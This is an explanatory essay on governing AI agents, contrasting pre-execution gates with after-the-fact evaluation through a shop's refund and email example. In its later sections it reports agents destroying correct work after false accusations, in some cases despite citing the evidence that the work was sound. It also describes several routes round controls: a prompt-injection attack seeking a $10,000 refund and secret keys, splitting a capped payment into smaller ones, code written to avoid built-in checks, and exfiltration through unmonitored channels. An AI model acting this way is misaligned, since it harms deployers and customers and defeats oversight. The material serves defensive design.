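# Governing AI decisions before they are carried out, and evaluating them afterwards

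## An agent's decision from proposal to consequence

An AI agent uses a language model to choose a sequence of actions, which it carries out to complete a task. Companies use agents to answer customers, change bookings, write software and pay bills. To keep an agent within its rules, a company can allow, change, delay or block an action while it is still a proposal, or let the action run and judge it afterwards from the record or the results. Many people who build and secure these systems think that stepping in first protects more. That is plainly true for some actions but less clear for others, partly because a mistake may not be visible before the action runs and partly because some mistakes are easy to correct.

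An online shop that sells kitchen goods uses an AI agent for customer service. The agent reads messages, looks up orders, issues refunds and sends emails. A customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived broken. The agent should find the order, check the shop's refund rules, refund $40 and send a short confirmation. But it could instead refund $400 and send a confirmation containing the home address and order history of a different customer with the same surname.

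### The agent, its path and the company behind it

In older customer-service software, a programmer fixes the sequence of steps in advance. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) defines an agent as a system that receives a task in ordinary language and uses a language model to decide, while it works, which actions to take, how many, and in what order.

An agent's path is the series of steps it has taken so far on a task. For the kettle, the path might be to read the message, search the customer records, open an order and read the refund rules. Kaptein and colleagues have seen paths ranging from a handful of steps to thousands. A step is an action only if it changes something outside the model, such as by moving money, sending a message or deleting a file. Searching the records changes nothing, so it is not an action. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?*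 (2026), a study of customer-service agents, makes a similar distinction and places the operational risk in the steps that write to a company's systems.

Harmless steps still matter because they affect whether a later action is harmful. In the kettle case, the agent searched by surname and the search returned two people, which did no harm in itself. The email became a leak because of what the agent had read earlier. A reviewer who saw only the email would see nothing unusual, since confirmation emails normally contain an address.

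The shop is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent into use and is responsible for what it does. Courts have begun to enforce that responsibility. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable because its chatbot had told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying a full-fare ticket, a policy the airline did not have. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this and, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars. Unlike that chatbot, which could only talk to customers, the shop's agent can spend the shop's money.

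### Six stages of an action

The two mistakes pass through the same stages.

| Stage | The refund | The email |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposal | The model writes a request to refund $400 | The model writes a request to send a message that contains the wrong person's data |
| Receipt | The shop's software reads the request | The shop's software reads the request |
| Execution | The software instructs the payment company | The software hands the message to the mail system |
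| Spread | The money reaches the customer, who may spend it | The customer reads the message and may forward it |
| Notice | A bookkeeper finds the mismatch at the end of the month | The customer complains, or nobody notices |
| Response | The shop asks for $360 back | The shop apologises, warns the other customer and asks the recipient to delete the message |

Proposal and execution are separate because a language model produces only text. To let it act, the deployer gives it a list of tools, each with a description and the details it requires. A refund tool, for example, might require an order number and an amount. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request with the tool's name and those details. According to Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*, the model never runs anything on its own. OpenAI's guide *Function calling* divides one round into five steps. The deployer's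 software sends the model the customer's message and the list of tools; the model returns a request; the software runs the matching code; the software sends back the result; and the model writes an answer or requests another tool. One reply can contain several requests, so the refund and the email may arrive together.

At first, the $400 refund is a few lines of text in the shop's own software, and the shop can do what it likes with them. Intervention before execution happens at this stage, before the software carries out the refund. This isn't always possible, because Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers, and these tools have usually finished by the time the deployer's software sees the request. Deployers normally run the tools for refunds and emails themselves.

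The gap closes at the point of commitment, after which nobody can stop the action. This is often slightly later than it seems. Gmail lets a sender cancel a message for between 5 and 30 seconds, after which, according to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*, the sender cannot recall it. Gmail holds the message for the chosen number of seconds before sending it, as Ask Leo!'s *How Does “Undo Send” Work?* explains, so the email commits when the wait ends. Similarly, the payment company Stripe gives businesses "a very short window" to cancel a refund, according to its help page *Canceling a refund*, though even then cancellation is not guaranteed for card refunds.

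Both actions therefore commit early. They differ in what the shop can do later.

Any other $360 will make up for the $360 that the shop overpaid. The customer can return the money, the shop can sue for it, or the shop can bear the loss from its agent's mistake. But recovery can be slow and partial. In May 2021 an employee of the cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com, while returning a deposit of 100 Australian dollars, typed a bank account number into the amount field and sent more than 10.4 million. The company took seven months to notice, according to Fox Business' *Crypto firm erroneously sent woman $7 million+ 'refund'*. By then the recipient and her partner had been able to spend freely, and the partner later received a three-year prison sentence for theft, as AAP's *Man jailed over mistaken $10.5m refund cash splash* reported. A police officer told a bail hearing that roughly 7 million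 had come back, according to CryptoPotato's *Crypto.com Customer Whose Partner Mistakenly Received $10.5M Has Been Granted Bail*. No AI was involved, but an agent with a refund tool and no limit on the amount could make the same mistake.

The email is worse, because no later payment can remove an address from a recipient's inbox or memory. In April 2026 an employee of Bee Cheng Hiang, a Singapore food company, asked an AI tool to write a program that would send marketing emails in batches. The program let the customers in each batch of 1,000 see one another's addresses, exposing those of more than 95,000 people. The employee had tested the program by checking activity logs but had not opened the test email. According to The Straits Times' *Bee Cheng Hiang customers’ e-mail addresses exposed*, the emails went out on April 25 and the data-protection regulator learned of the breach on April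 27. The company stopped the mailing, corrected the code, notified the customers and later required two members of staff to check every bulk email. These were sensible responses, and the regulator found no sign that anyone had misused the addresses, but none of them could make the exposed addresses private again. Stopping the mailing could help only customers whose batch had not yet gone out, since each batch had its own point of commitment.

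(No agent acted alone here either. AI wrote the code, a person ran it, and the regulator put the incident down to human error.)

The two mistakes also harm different parties. The shop loses the $360, and the leak harms the other customer, who never wrote to the shop about a kettle and can't know about it unless the shop finds out and tells them.

### Why the shop cannot check every decision before release

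The shop can test the agent before launch by running it on a thousand old complaints and correcting whatever goes wrong. This testing is worthwhile, but it cannot cover everything the agent will later do, because the agent may handle the same complaint differently from one day to the next.

Runs of the same agent can differ because a language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, usually picking each one partly at random from the likely candidates. Each token depends on all the text before it, so a small difference near the start can grow into a different plan. Developers can turn off the random picking by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, but this does not make runs identical. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of agents on programming tasks and found that success rates still varied at temperature zero,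 because the machines that serve a model round numbers and group requests in ways that shift slightly each time. Runs of the same agent often diverged within the first few percent of the text. At its ordinary temperature, one agent solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average run, but only 15.5% in five attempts out of five.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested how consistently six models used business tools. Each model did 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact or scheduling a meeting, ten times each. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so any variation came from the models. The order in which the models used the tools was fairly stable, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical. The details they passed to the tools were less consistent, at 0.69, and varied more when requests were vague. Most of that variation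 was harmless, such as a differently worded search or another date format. However, the models are now old, and this finding does not carry over well to refunds, where the details are an amount and an account, and changing the amount always changes the refund.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied a setting closer to the shop in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. One of their two test sets simulates customer service, with refunds, booking changes and cancellations. Models that could complete a task often failed it on another attempt, and this had improved little over two years. The newest models broke the rules much less often than the older ones, but the most common violation across all the models, as judged by another language model, was an incorrect charge or refund.

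Chance is only part of the difficulty. An agent that chooses among ten tools at each of eight steps can use them in a hundred million different orders, even before counting differences in amounts, recipients and wording, and real customers will write things that no test contains. Kaptein and colleagues conclude that checking an agent's behaviour at design time is impossible in the ordinary sense because "there is no single behavior to verify". That is right about whole paths, but a deployer can still rule out some actions in advance. An agent will not email anyone if it has no email tool and cannot run code that would send email another way. For actions that remain possible, testing shows only how often the agent goes wrong. It might show the shop that one refund in five hundred is wrong, but not which one.

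### Two older traditions

People checked actions beforehand and judged them afterwards long before AI agents existed. Computer security uses access checks, which determine whether a user or program may open a file or make a payment, and audit logs, which record what users and programs did for later review. The law similarly uses safety rules, such as speed limits, which apply before anyone comes to harm, and liability, which makes whoever caused a harm pay for it afterwards.

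Security tools need to be adapted for agents. An ordinary access check tests whether the agent may read customer records and whether it may send email. The shop's agent needs both permissions for its daily work, so the check allows each step of the leak.

Some practitioners favor checking an agent's actions before they are carried out. In Help Net Security's *What happens when AI agent governance is missing at scale*, Gourab Basu, head of engineering at the software vendor meshIQ, describes a rule under which refunds below $100 go through and larger ones wait until a person confirms them. Enforced before a refund is issued, this rule would have caught the $400 kettle but not the email. An article for ISACA, a professional association for information-systems auditors, also favors checking first and adds that most companies can log what their AI systems did but cannot interrupt them. Both sources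 offer opinions without measurements. Kaptein and colleagues argue that a company should aim to evaluate actions before they run and rely on reviewing logs only where it cannot intercept them. They also point out that a system that blocks every task prevents every violation but gets no work done, so any comparison has to count the proper refunds a check delays as well as the improper ones it stops.

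Checking an agent's decision before execution requires a point between the request and the action where the check can run, and enough information at that point to tell, for example, a wrong refund from a right one. Judging the decision afterwards requires a record that somebody reads while at least some of the damage can still be repaired.

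## Where the line falls between intervening and evaluating

A bookkeeper who finds the $400 refund at the end of the month is evaluating it, and a program that holds the refund until a manager agrees is intervening. Many of the measures companies and governments apply to AI agents are harder to classify. For example, the shop might tell its agent, in its standing instructions, never to refund more than the price of the order. The agent receives this rule before every conversation, but nothing stops the payment if it requests $400 anyway.

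Intervening and evaluating are hard to tell apart partly because people don't distinguish when governance happens, what it acts on, and whether it can change the outcome. A company may say it oversees its agent in real time and mean only that a dashboard updates every second. This describes the timing of the oversight, but not whether anyone watching the dashboard can stop a payment.

### Timing, target and power

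Intervention before execution means allowing, changing, delaying or blocking a particular action that the agent has proposed, before its point of commitment. It requires power over that action, so allowing a refund counts as intervention only if the shop's software, or a person, could also have refused it.

Evaluation means judging an action from its record or results after the software has carried it out. It can cover one refund or a year of them. It may lead the shop to recover the money or change the agent, but it comes too late to stop the refund from going out.

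Intervening and evaluating can use exactly the same test. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) treats a system's history as a sequence of input-output pairs, p₁ to pₙ, and a rule as a function f that takes a history and returns a value such as "satisfied", "violated" or "not settled yet". A monitor is a program that computes f. A log auditor takes a finished log and computes f(p₁), then f(p₁, p₂), and so on to the end, giving one verdict per step. Anyone who has a monitor can therefore build an auditor by using the monitor for each of these computations.

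One of their sample rules forbids shipping a product before the payment clears. Suppose the shop's agent looks up an order, ships a kettle and only then confirms the payment. The verdict is "not settled yet" after the lookup and "violated" after each of the next two steps, whether a monitor computes it that day or an auditor computes it a year later.

Alamdari and her co-authors describe an "intervening monitor", a program that receives the agent's proposed next output along with the history. It can replace the agent's input, its output or both, provided that the replacement makes the wanted behaviour at least as likely over a chosen number of coming steps as the original would have. An ordinary monitor only reports, so even a correct and timely verdict may not change what the agent does.

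Companies sometimes deliberately check an AI system's actions in advance without blocking any. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running any new rule in a flag-only mode first, in which the software scores each proposed action, records the score and lets the action go ahead. This check happens early enough to be an intervention, but it isn't one because it doesn't stop the action. It becomes part of an evaluation when somebody reads the scores.

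Intervention also requires a proposed action. Another sample rule requires a company that receives a valid invoice to pay it eventually. Because payment at any later date satisfies the rule, f never returns "violated", however long the invoice goes unpaid. An agent that neglects the invoice proposes nothing for a gate to block, but a person reviewing old unpaid invoices would see the problem at once.

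### Control and oversight

According to *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025), regulators and researchers often use "control" and "oversight" as if they meant the same thing. This matters because companies need to know what counts as human oversight to comply with laws that require it, such as the EU AI Act.

Their own definitions start from a grid that researchers developed for autonomous weapons. The columns are the periods before, during and after a weapon's deployment. *Value elicitation on a scenario of autonomous weapon system deployment* describes the rows as engineering, the socio-technical layer and governance. Engineering is a mechanism that compares a device's output with its goal and corrects the difference. The socio-technical layer covers which person or system has power over another's behaviour, and governance covers which institutions supervise the rest.

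Manheim and Homewood use "control" for engineering and socio-technical measures taken before and during deployment to prevent failures. They use "oversight" for anything done afterwards, and for policy-level measures at any stage. Oversight is meant to detect failures, repair them or give people reasons to avoid future ones.

Red-teaming, in which people attack a system before release to find its faults, is active, preventive oversight. Anomaly detection is preventive but passive, because nobody watches continuously and a program alerts a person when something looks odd. Manheim and Homewood's diagram puts prevention only under active oversight, so their scheme isn't quite consistent. Remedial oversight puts things right, for instance by correcting wrong decisions, hearing appeals or making a firm pay for the harm. Some passive oversight repairs nothing in the case at hand. Accident reports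 help a firm and its competitors avoid a repeat. The prospect of later scrutiny gives managers a reason to be careful now, which Manheim and Homewood call anticipatory oversight.

They say that preventive oversight needs control, because finding a fault doesn't fix it. Suppose a red team discovers that the shop's agent will refund any sum to a customer who claims to be the manager. Customers can keep doing this until somebody caps the refund tool, which is a form of control. Similarly, an anomaly alert prevents nothing unless the person who receives it can halt the agent.

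Control requires either limits defined in advance or a person who judges on the spot. Where the limits are incomplete, continuing oversight has to fill the gap. Engineers can define all the limits for a fuel-injection pump, but not for an agent that reads whatever customers write.

### Seven hard cases

Control is broader than intervention before execution because it includes anything a developer builds into the system before launch, and oversight is broader than evaluation after the fact because it includes policy and red-teaming. Sorting the cases below into control and oversight therefore gives different results from sorting them into intervention and evaluation. The middle column applies Manheim and Homewood's definitions.

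| Case | Control or oversight | Intervention or evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An instruction in the prompt | Control | Neither |
| A permission the agent never had | Control | Intervention if the software refuses a request; neither if no such tool exists |
| Safety training | Control | Neither |
| Testing before release | Active preventive oversight | Evaluation of the test actions |
| A government licence for a model | Oversight | Neither |
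| An alert halfway through a long task | Passive preventive oversight, then control if somebody steps in | Evaluation of the finished actions; intervention on the rest if somebody can stop them |
| Inspection at the end of a production line | Either | Depends on which action is in question |

Manheim and Homewood count a prompt as control because the deployer sets it beforehand and it makes failures rarer. If a user reaches the same model with a different prompt and gets a forbidden answer, they say the user has got round a control, not that there never was one. Kaptein and his co-authors say that prompting is "not a case at all" of evaluating an action against a rule, because it only shifts the odds of what the agent will propose. Both groups agree on what a prompt does. The shop's instruction makes a $400 refund less likely, but nothing blocks the refund if the agent requests it. They disagree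 on whether lowering the odds is enough to call the prompt a "control".

Researchers disagree in the same way about safety training. In one common method, people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the higher-rated ones. Manheim and Homewood classify this as control set in advance, which a user may undo by training the model further. McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, calls it conditioning because it makes some outputs unlikely but none impossible.

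Yet a sentence in a prompt can be part of an intervention. Alamdari's group describes a monitor that, when it predicts a violation, adds a reminder of the relevant rule to the model's input and has the model write a new output to replace the one it was going to use. If the same reminder had been in the prompt since launch, it would influence every proposal slightly instead of causing one to be replaced.

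Kaptein et al. treat permissions as a real but crude form of enforcement, which considers which agent is asking and what type of action it wants but ignores what the agent did before. If the shop has a refund tool and its software refuses this agent access, the refusal is an intervention decided in advance. If the shop never built a refund tool, the agent has nothing to request, and the limit is a design decision rather than an intervention. The customer can't tell these cases apart, but the shop can, because a refusal leaves evidence that the agent tried to use the tool.

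Whether a procedure such as testing counts as intervening or evaluating depends on the action in question. When the agent refunds a dummy account in a test run and testers judge that refund from the record, they are evaluating it after the fact. Their verdict may decide whether the shop launches the agent at all. But the test can only help predict how the agent will handle a later, real refund. Nobody has yet judged that refund or had the chance to stop it.

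Licensing is hard to place in Manheim and Homewood's scheme. It happens before a model operates and can keep the model off the market, which sounds like control, but they class every policy-level mechanism as oversight. This makes some sense, because a licensing authority rules on the model as a whole and never sees the agent's individual requests, such as the kettle refund. If the authority withdraws the licence after a run of bad refunds, it has evaluated those refunds and prevented later ones without looking at any proposed action.

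An alert during a long task can evaluate the actions already taken and lead to an intervention in the rest. Say the shop recalls a faulty kettle and has the agent refund 200 buyers. After the sixtieth refund, a program detects that the amounts are ten times too high and sends an alert. For the 60 refunds already sent, the alert is an evaluation. For the other 140, it can lead to an intervention if it pauses the agent or reaches someone who can. If a manager first sees it the next morning, after all 200 refunds have gone out, it is an evaluation of all of them.

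The misdirected email follows the same pattern within a single customer's case. An alert that fires when the agent opens the wrong person's record comes too late to stop that step, but the email has not yet been sent. A monitor can therefore evaluate a completed step to stop a later one, and much intervention on agents has to work this way.

Manheim and Homewood use the production line to show that whether an inspection counts as oversight or control can depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. If the automated line and the human inspector are separate systems, the inspector oversees the line and remedies its mistakes. If they form one system, that system has a person in the loop who controls what leaves the factory. Manheim and Homewood apply a similar argument to models that write out their reasoning before answering. Such a model may consider an unacceptable answer and then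 drop it, which looks like a correction after the fact unless the reasoning and the answer are treated as parts of one system.

They leave the choice to management and insist that it has practical effects, since it changes how the company documents and runs the process. But management has less freedom to choose once it is clear which harm is at stake. An inspector who finds a cracked kettle is too late to save the factory the steel and labour that went into it, but in time to keep a customer from burning a hand. Similarly, a program that scans the agent's draft emails evaluates the drafting after the fact and intervenes before the emails are sent.

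### Whether a log governs anything

Some practitioners go further and count only influence over live actions as "governance". The article for ISACA argues that a company governs an AI system only if something can limit or halt a risky step while it is under way, and that a record written afterwards isn't enough. Its example is an employee who asks an internal assistant to summarise a sensitive transaction, where the assistant draws on documents the employee isn't allowed to see. By the time anyone can reconstruct this from the log, the employee has read the summary.

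The simplest argument for this position is that the agent would have acted the same way without the log. McCann, who works at the software company Mashin, puts it as "Observation is not governance". On this account, a monitor that gains the power to block actions is no longer a monitor but a boundary that governs. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, adds that ordinary logs are also poor historical records. They record that a refund went out but not whether any rule permitted it, so an investigator can't reconstruct why the software allowed it. In some cases, a review afterwards also comes too late to be useful. In *Governing AI that actually listens*, an opinion piece from 2026, Mavračić imagines a device that decides at two in the morning whether to give a patient insulin, where reviewing the dose at breakfast would be of little use to that patient.

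McCann also makes an arithmetic argument. Suppose a monitor covers 99% of the routes by which an agent can act, and each action independently has a 1% chance of taking a route it doesn't cover. The chance that at least one of n actions goes unmonitored is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% after 100 actions and 99.996% after 1,000. For example, a filter may check the agent's emails for private data while the agent sends the data out through a web browser, inside a web address.

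This argument supports complete coverage but gives little reason to act beforehand. Most actions that escape a monitor will be harmless, and a gate that covers 99% of routes leaves the same gap as a monitor that covers 99%. McCann's remedy is an architecture in which the agent's code can affect things only by sending a request through the gate. But as McCann points out, such a system also produces a complete record, so it would serve an auditor just as well.

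(Kaptein and Fatmi both have ties to companies, Kyvvu and Faramesh Labs, that develop software for checking agents' actions before they run. That is no reason to dismiss the argument, though it may help to explain why the word "governance" has become something to fight over.)

The objection to this definition is that it would put much of what courts, auditors and regulators do outside governance. The political scientist Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. All of this is retrospective. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* likewise describes accountability as something that "basically takes place ex post", although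 a forum may observe the conduct as it happens.

Accountants don't share the practitioners' vocabulary either. The American standard for auditing companies' financial controls, PCAOB's *AS 2201*, divides controls into preventive ones, which stop errors or fraud from occurring, and detective ones, which find errors or fraud that have already occurred. Effective control often combines the two, according to the standard. The shop's bookkeeper is a detective control. She arrives too late to stop the refund but may catch the mistake before the shop publishes its accounts, much like the inspector on the production line.

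Evaluating decisions afterwards can also influence them beforehand, because people expect to be judged. Bovens counts prevention and anticipation as part of what accountability does. The dispute depends on who anticipates the judgment. A shop that has heard of the tribunal ruling against Air Canada has a reason to cap its refund tool before anything goes wrong, but its agent has no money to lose and won't appear before a tribunal. So judgment after the fact governs the deployer, and the deployer governs the agent, partly by building the gates that the practitioners want. The practitioners are right that a log doesn't change the refund it describes, but wrong to conclude that it has no effect on the company.

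Keeping a log is only observation unless someone with authority reads it. Bovens makes the same point about open government, where publishing information does not amount to accountability because it need not involve scrutiny by anyone in particular. In his view, being held to account differs from merely providing information because sanctions are possible, even if the forum receiving the account never imposes them.

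The record must also be usable by those who review the system's actions. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes logs, which programmers write to find faults and which may be incomplete, from audit records, which have a fixed structure and let an outsider establish what the system did and under whose authority. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for authorised parties to be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's actions both while it works and afterwards.

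This reply has limits, because institutions also govern at the moment of action. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) argues that institutions have long required independent evidence that the preconditions for consequential actions hold, without trying to govern the reasoning of the person who acts. In many countries, for instance, a notary checks the papers before ownership of a house is transferred. Bovens himself allows that a forum may have the power to veto the actor's decisions.

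Even a perfect gate does not remove the need to evaluate results. McCann acknowledges that such a gate enforces whatever policy it receives, including a bad one, and he leaves accountability and legitimacy outside the scope of his argument. If the shop's rule allows every refund below $100, and the agent pays $90 to everyone who complains about a $40 kettle, the gate works correctly and the shop overpays by $50 each time. Somebody has to review the refunds to notice that the rule is wrong.

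When a company can intercept a single action, Kaptein and his co-authors' preference for checking first is reasonable, because the check doesn't remove any of the company's options afterwards. This reasoning doesn't apply to every deployer. A company that rents an agent from an outside supplier may receive logs but be unable to stop an action, though it can still demand an explanation, claim its money back or end the contract.

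## How a proposed action is checked before it runs

If the shop checks its agent's actions in advance, its software holds the request for the kettle refund instead of passing it to the payment company. The software then gathers the facts the shop's rules depend on, applies the rules and decides what to do with the request.

The software needs facts to check an action, and gathering them is easy to overlook. To apply a rule against refunding more than the customer paid, it needs the price of the order. It should take the price from the shop's order database and not from the agent, which may have misread the order or repeated a customer's false claim. To check an email before the agent sends it, the software needs the recipient, the text and perhaps the records the agent opened earlier in the conversation.

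It can then do one of five things.

| Intervention | The $400 refund | The email with another customer's data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allow | The money goes out | The email goes out |
| Change | The software lowers the amount to $40 | The software removes the other customer's details |
| Pause for approval | A manager approves or refuses the refund, then the agent carries on | A manager reads the draft, then the agent carries on |
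| Block | The software refuses the request | The software refuses the request |
| Hand over | An employee takes over the complaint | An employee takes over the complaint |

Changing a request without telling the agent is risky. If the software lowers the amount from $400 to $40, the agent may still tell the customer that $400 is on its way.

Systems differ in the outcomes a check can have and in what they mean by blocking. Kaptein and colleagues describe three outcomes: pass, steer and block. Steering pauses the agent while the software adds a hint about the rules to the agent's context, asks a person for approval or alerts someone. Blocking ends the whole task. Google's semantic governance policies, a service for companies that run agents, return only "allow" or "deny". According to Google Cloud, a denial goes back to the agent with a reason, so that the agent can explain it to the user.

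An agent that receives the reason for a refusal can also try again. It may correct the refund to $40, which is what the shop wants, or it may request ten refunds of $40, each of which would pass a check on single refunds. *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?*, an article from the market-research firm Forrester, gives the example of a company that caps each payment at $1,000. When asked for $5,000, the company's agent makes five payments of $1,000. Some vendors deal with this by allowing only one payment per invoice number. The shop could do the same with order numbers.

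### The reference monitor

A check that every request must pass is an old idea in computer security. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and a panel of experts studied how to make this safe. Anderson (1972) reports in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* that the panel's main worry was that a single hostile user could alter the operating system and switch off its security checks. Designers of commercial computers had assumed that nobody would try this, so their controls protected against accidents but not attacks. The panel saw little chance of securing such a computer by adding protection later.

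The design associated with this work is the reference monitor, a component that allows or refuses each request a program makes to read or change data. Every request must pass through it, the programs it governs must be unable to alter it, and it must be simple enough for people to analyse and test completely. People need to analyse it because attacking a system is a poor way to show that it is safe. As far as the panel knew, every team that had tried to break into a computer had succeeded, and Anderson pointed out that a failed attempt would still have left the system's security unknown.

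If the shop's gate were a reference monitor, the payment company would accept refunds only from the gate, so that no refund could bypass the check. The agent would be unable to edit the gate's code or rules, and a person could read the rules and work out what they would do in every case.

Anyone who writes to the shop's agent can try to steer it. Google published an open-source refund agent to demonstrate this danger. *Google's $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an attack in which a customer with a $149 order tells the agent to refund $10,000 and to run code that would expose the company's secret keys. Google's design puts a gateway with fixed rules, including transaction limits, between the agent and the systems it can affect. Any code the agent writes runs in a sealed environment with no network connection and a five-second time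 limit, which blocks one way of bypassing the gateway. Each change to the refund database also carries a cryptographic signature. If an attacker changes a refund from $149 to $10,000 directly in the database, the signature no longer matches and a later audit raises an alert.

### Rules that take account of the path

Checking a refund against Google's transaction limit requires only the refund amount and the limit. Other rules depend on what the agent has already done. Kaptein and colleagues cover both kinds by defining a policy as a function πⱼ(A, P, s, Σ), where A is the agent, including whatever the company has registered about it, P is its path so far, s is the proposed action, and Σ is a set of shared records about all the company's agents. The function returns the probability that carrying out s would break rule j. A fixed permission is a function that ignores P and Σ and returns either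 0 or 1.

One of their sample policies checks for leaks. The company rates the sensitivity of each data source, say from 0 to 5. When the agent proposes to send something outside the company, the policy returns the highest rating among the sources the agent has accessed so far, divided by 5. For any other action it returns 0. Suppose the company rates customer records at 4. Reading a record scores 0 because nothing leaves the company, and an outside email from an agent that has read nothing sensitive also scores 0. But if the agent reads a record and then proposes the email, the email scores 4/5, or 0.8. Since each step is harmless alone, the policy can detect the possible leak only because it takes the agent's path as an input.

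This policy would work badly for the shop, because nearly every proper confirmation email follows a lookup of a customer's record and would also score 0.8. The shop would do better to compare the address in the email with the recipient's entry in the customer database, which doesn't require the path. The path matters more when the text doesn't show where its contents came from. Kaptein and colleagues note that a filter can find a social security number in an email but can't tell that the agent read confidential deal documents before writing it.

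The gate can keep a short summary of the path so that it does not have to reread the whole path before every action. The summary might include the highest rating so far, the number of steps and whether a person has approved anything, and the gate can update it after each step.

The shared records are meant to catch violations that no single agent commits. In another of Forrester's examples, a company allows one message per customer per day, and five agents, each responsible for a different product line, write to the same customer on the same day. Each agent has kept to the limit, so only a record that covers all five would reveal the breach.

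Several rules usually apply to one action, so the gate has to combine their scores. Kaptein and colleagues use this formula:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

The result, v, is the probability that the action breaks at least one rule. If the probabilities of breaking three rules are 0.1, 0.2 and 0, then v = 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.28. The company sets thresholds on v for allowing, steering or blocking the action.

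Multiplying in this way assumes that violations of different rules are independent. They often won't be, because two rules about customer data are likely to be broken by the same email. If the 0.1 violation occurs only when the 0.2 violation does, the correct figure is 0.2, and if the two never occur together, it is 0.3. The error is small with two rules, but with twenty rules that each return 0.05, the formula gives 0.64, while the correct figure could be as low as 0.05 if all twenty detect the same problem. Kaptein and colleagues list a version of this as an open problem, noting that many low scores can add up to a block that no single rule would have caused.

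The scores are a bigger difficulty. A score of 0.2 means that one such action in five breaks the rule only if someone has checked the scores against many past cases that people have judged, and there aren't yet enough of those records. The paper's working example is Kyvvu's own product, whose scores show how serious a concern is rather than how likely, so putting them through a formula for probabilities gives a number with no clear meaning. The paper reports no experiments, so the framework rests on argument. According to the paper, most of the rules companies need give a plain yes or no, and for those the formula stops any action that breaks a rule.

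### Leaving the check to the agent

Prompts and fixed permissions are simpler than an outside gate, but a customer's message or a model update can stop a prompt from working, and permission to send emails also allows the agent to send one to the wrong person. A third simple option is to have the agent stop before each important action and compare its plan with the rules.

Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) argue in *Think Before You Act* that the agent should check itself. In their design, it consults four layers of rules, covering the whole company, the workflow, the particular agent and the present situation, and then proceeds, corrects its plan or refers the matter to a person. They reason from psychology that people who have made a rule their own tend to follow it even when nobody is watching, while people who merely fear punishment do not. They expect the same difference between an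 agent that reasons about rules and one with a filter around it. An agent that checks itself can also apply rules written in ordinary language, and it leaves a written account of its reasons.

But the analogy fails where the argument depends on it, as Bandara and colleagues partly concede. An employee absorbs a company's rules over years of working there, whereas a model reads them afresh from its context each time, may reach a different conclusion on another run, and can be manipulated by a cleverly worded message. Its reflection is therefore more like a long prompt than an employee's conscience. These limits are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion, drawn from case studies, that building the rules into the agent's reasoning produces more consistent compliance than enforcing them from outside.

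Checks built into the agent's own program run under the agent's authority, and Kaptein and colleagues point out that an agent able to write code could in principle write code that avoids them. A company can test, update and audit a gate outside the agent's program without changing the agent.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, built such an outside layer for simulated robots. Over 1,000 randomised trials, it intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions, and rival methods that also checked actions against rules before execution did equally well. The new layer did better when conditions changed while a robot was already moving. Because it kept monitoring, it detected 61.3% of the violations that followed, while methods that only checked beforehand detected none. A single refund takes effect almost at once, which leaves little to monitor. A bulk job is more like the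 robot's movement, because a check made at the start may no longer hold for the hundredth customer.

### A written rule against a gate

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested written instructions and outside gates on the same failure. They built 365 tasks in which an agent's work is correct but the agent is then falsely blamed for a fault. The agent can't reach the systems that hold the facts needed to settle the matter, so it should leave the work alone and ask for evidence.

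In one task, a manager blames an error on the setting that links a website to its security certificate. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that no replacement certificate existed and that removing the setting would disable secure connections, but it removed the setting anyway. Mao and colleagues measured such harm by replaying events that depend on the work. In this case, they replayed 60 attempts to connect to the site securely, all of which fail once the setting is gone.

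Across 14 models, false accusations led agents to damage correct work in 12.5% to 60.06% of runs. The stronger models often damaged the work after citing the evidence that it was right. Claude Opus 5 did this damage in 19.66% of runs, and in more than half of those it first made full use of that evidence. This counts against relying on an agent's reflection alone, since in these cases the agents reasoned soundly and then acted against their own reasoning.

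Mao and colleagues then tried three remedies with two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, each running in four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools).

The written evidence rule was an instruction in the session that required the agent to present new evidence, checkable in the workspace, before undoing, deleting or reversing verified work. Every tool stayed available, so nothing enforced the rule. The gate on irreversible actions was software in the harness that intercepted the same destructive requests and held them until the agent cited such evidence or the user confirmed a second time. The live-signal gate worked the same way but was active only when the recent transcript looked as though the agent was accepting false blame or ignoring evidence.

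| Remedy | Runs with damage | Average share of replayed events that failed | Severity of false confessions (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.89% | 34.38% | 37.57 |
| Written evidence rule | 13.15% | 11.38% | 16.32 |
| Gate on irreversible actions | 11.91% | 9.56% | 21.62 |
| Live-signal gate | 10.82% | 8.88% | 17.09 |

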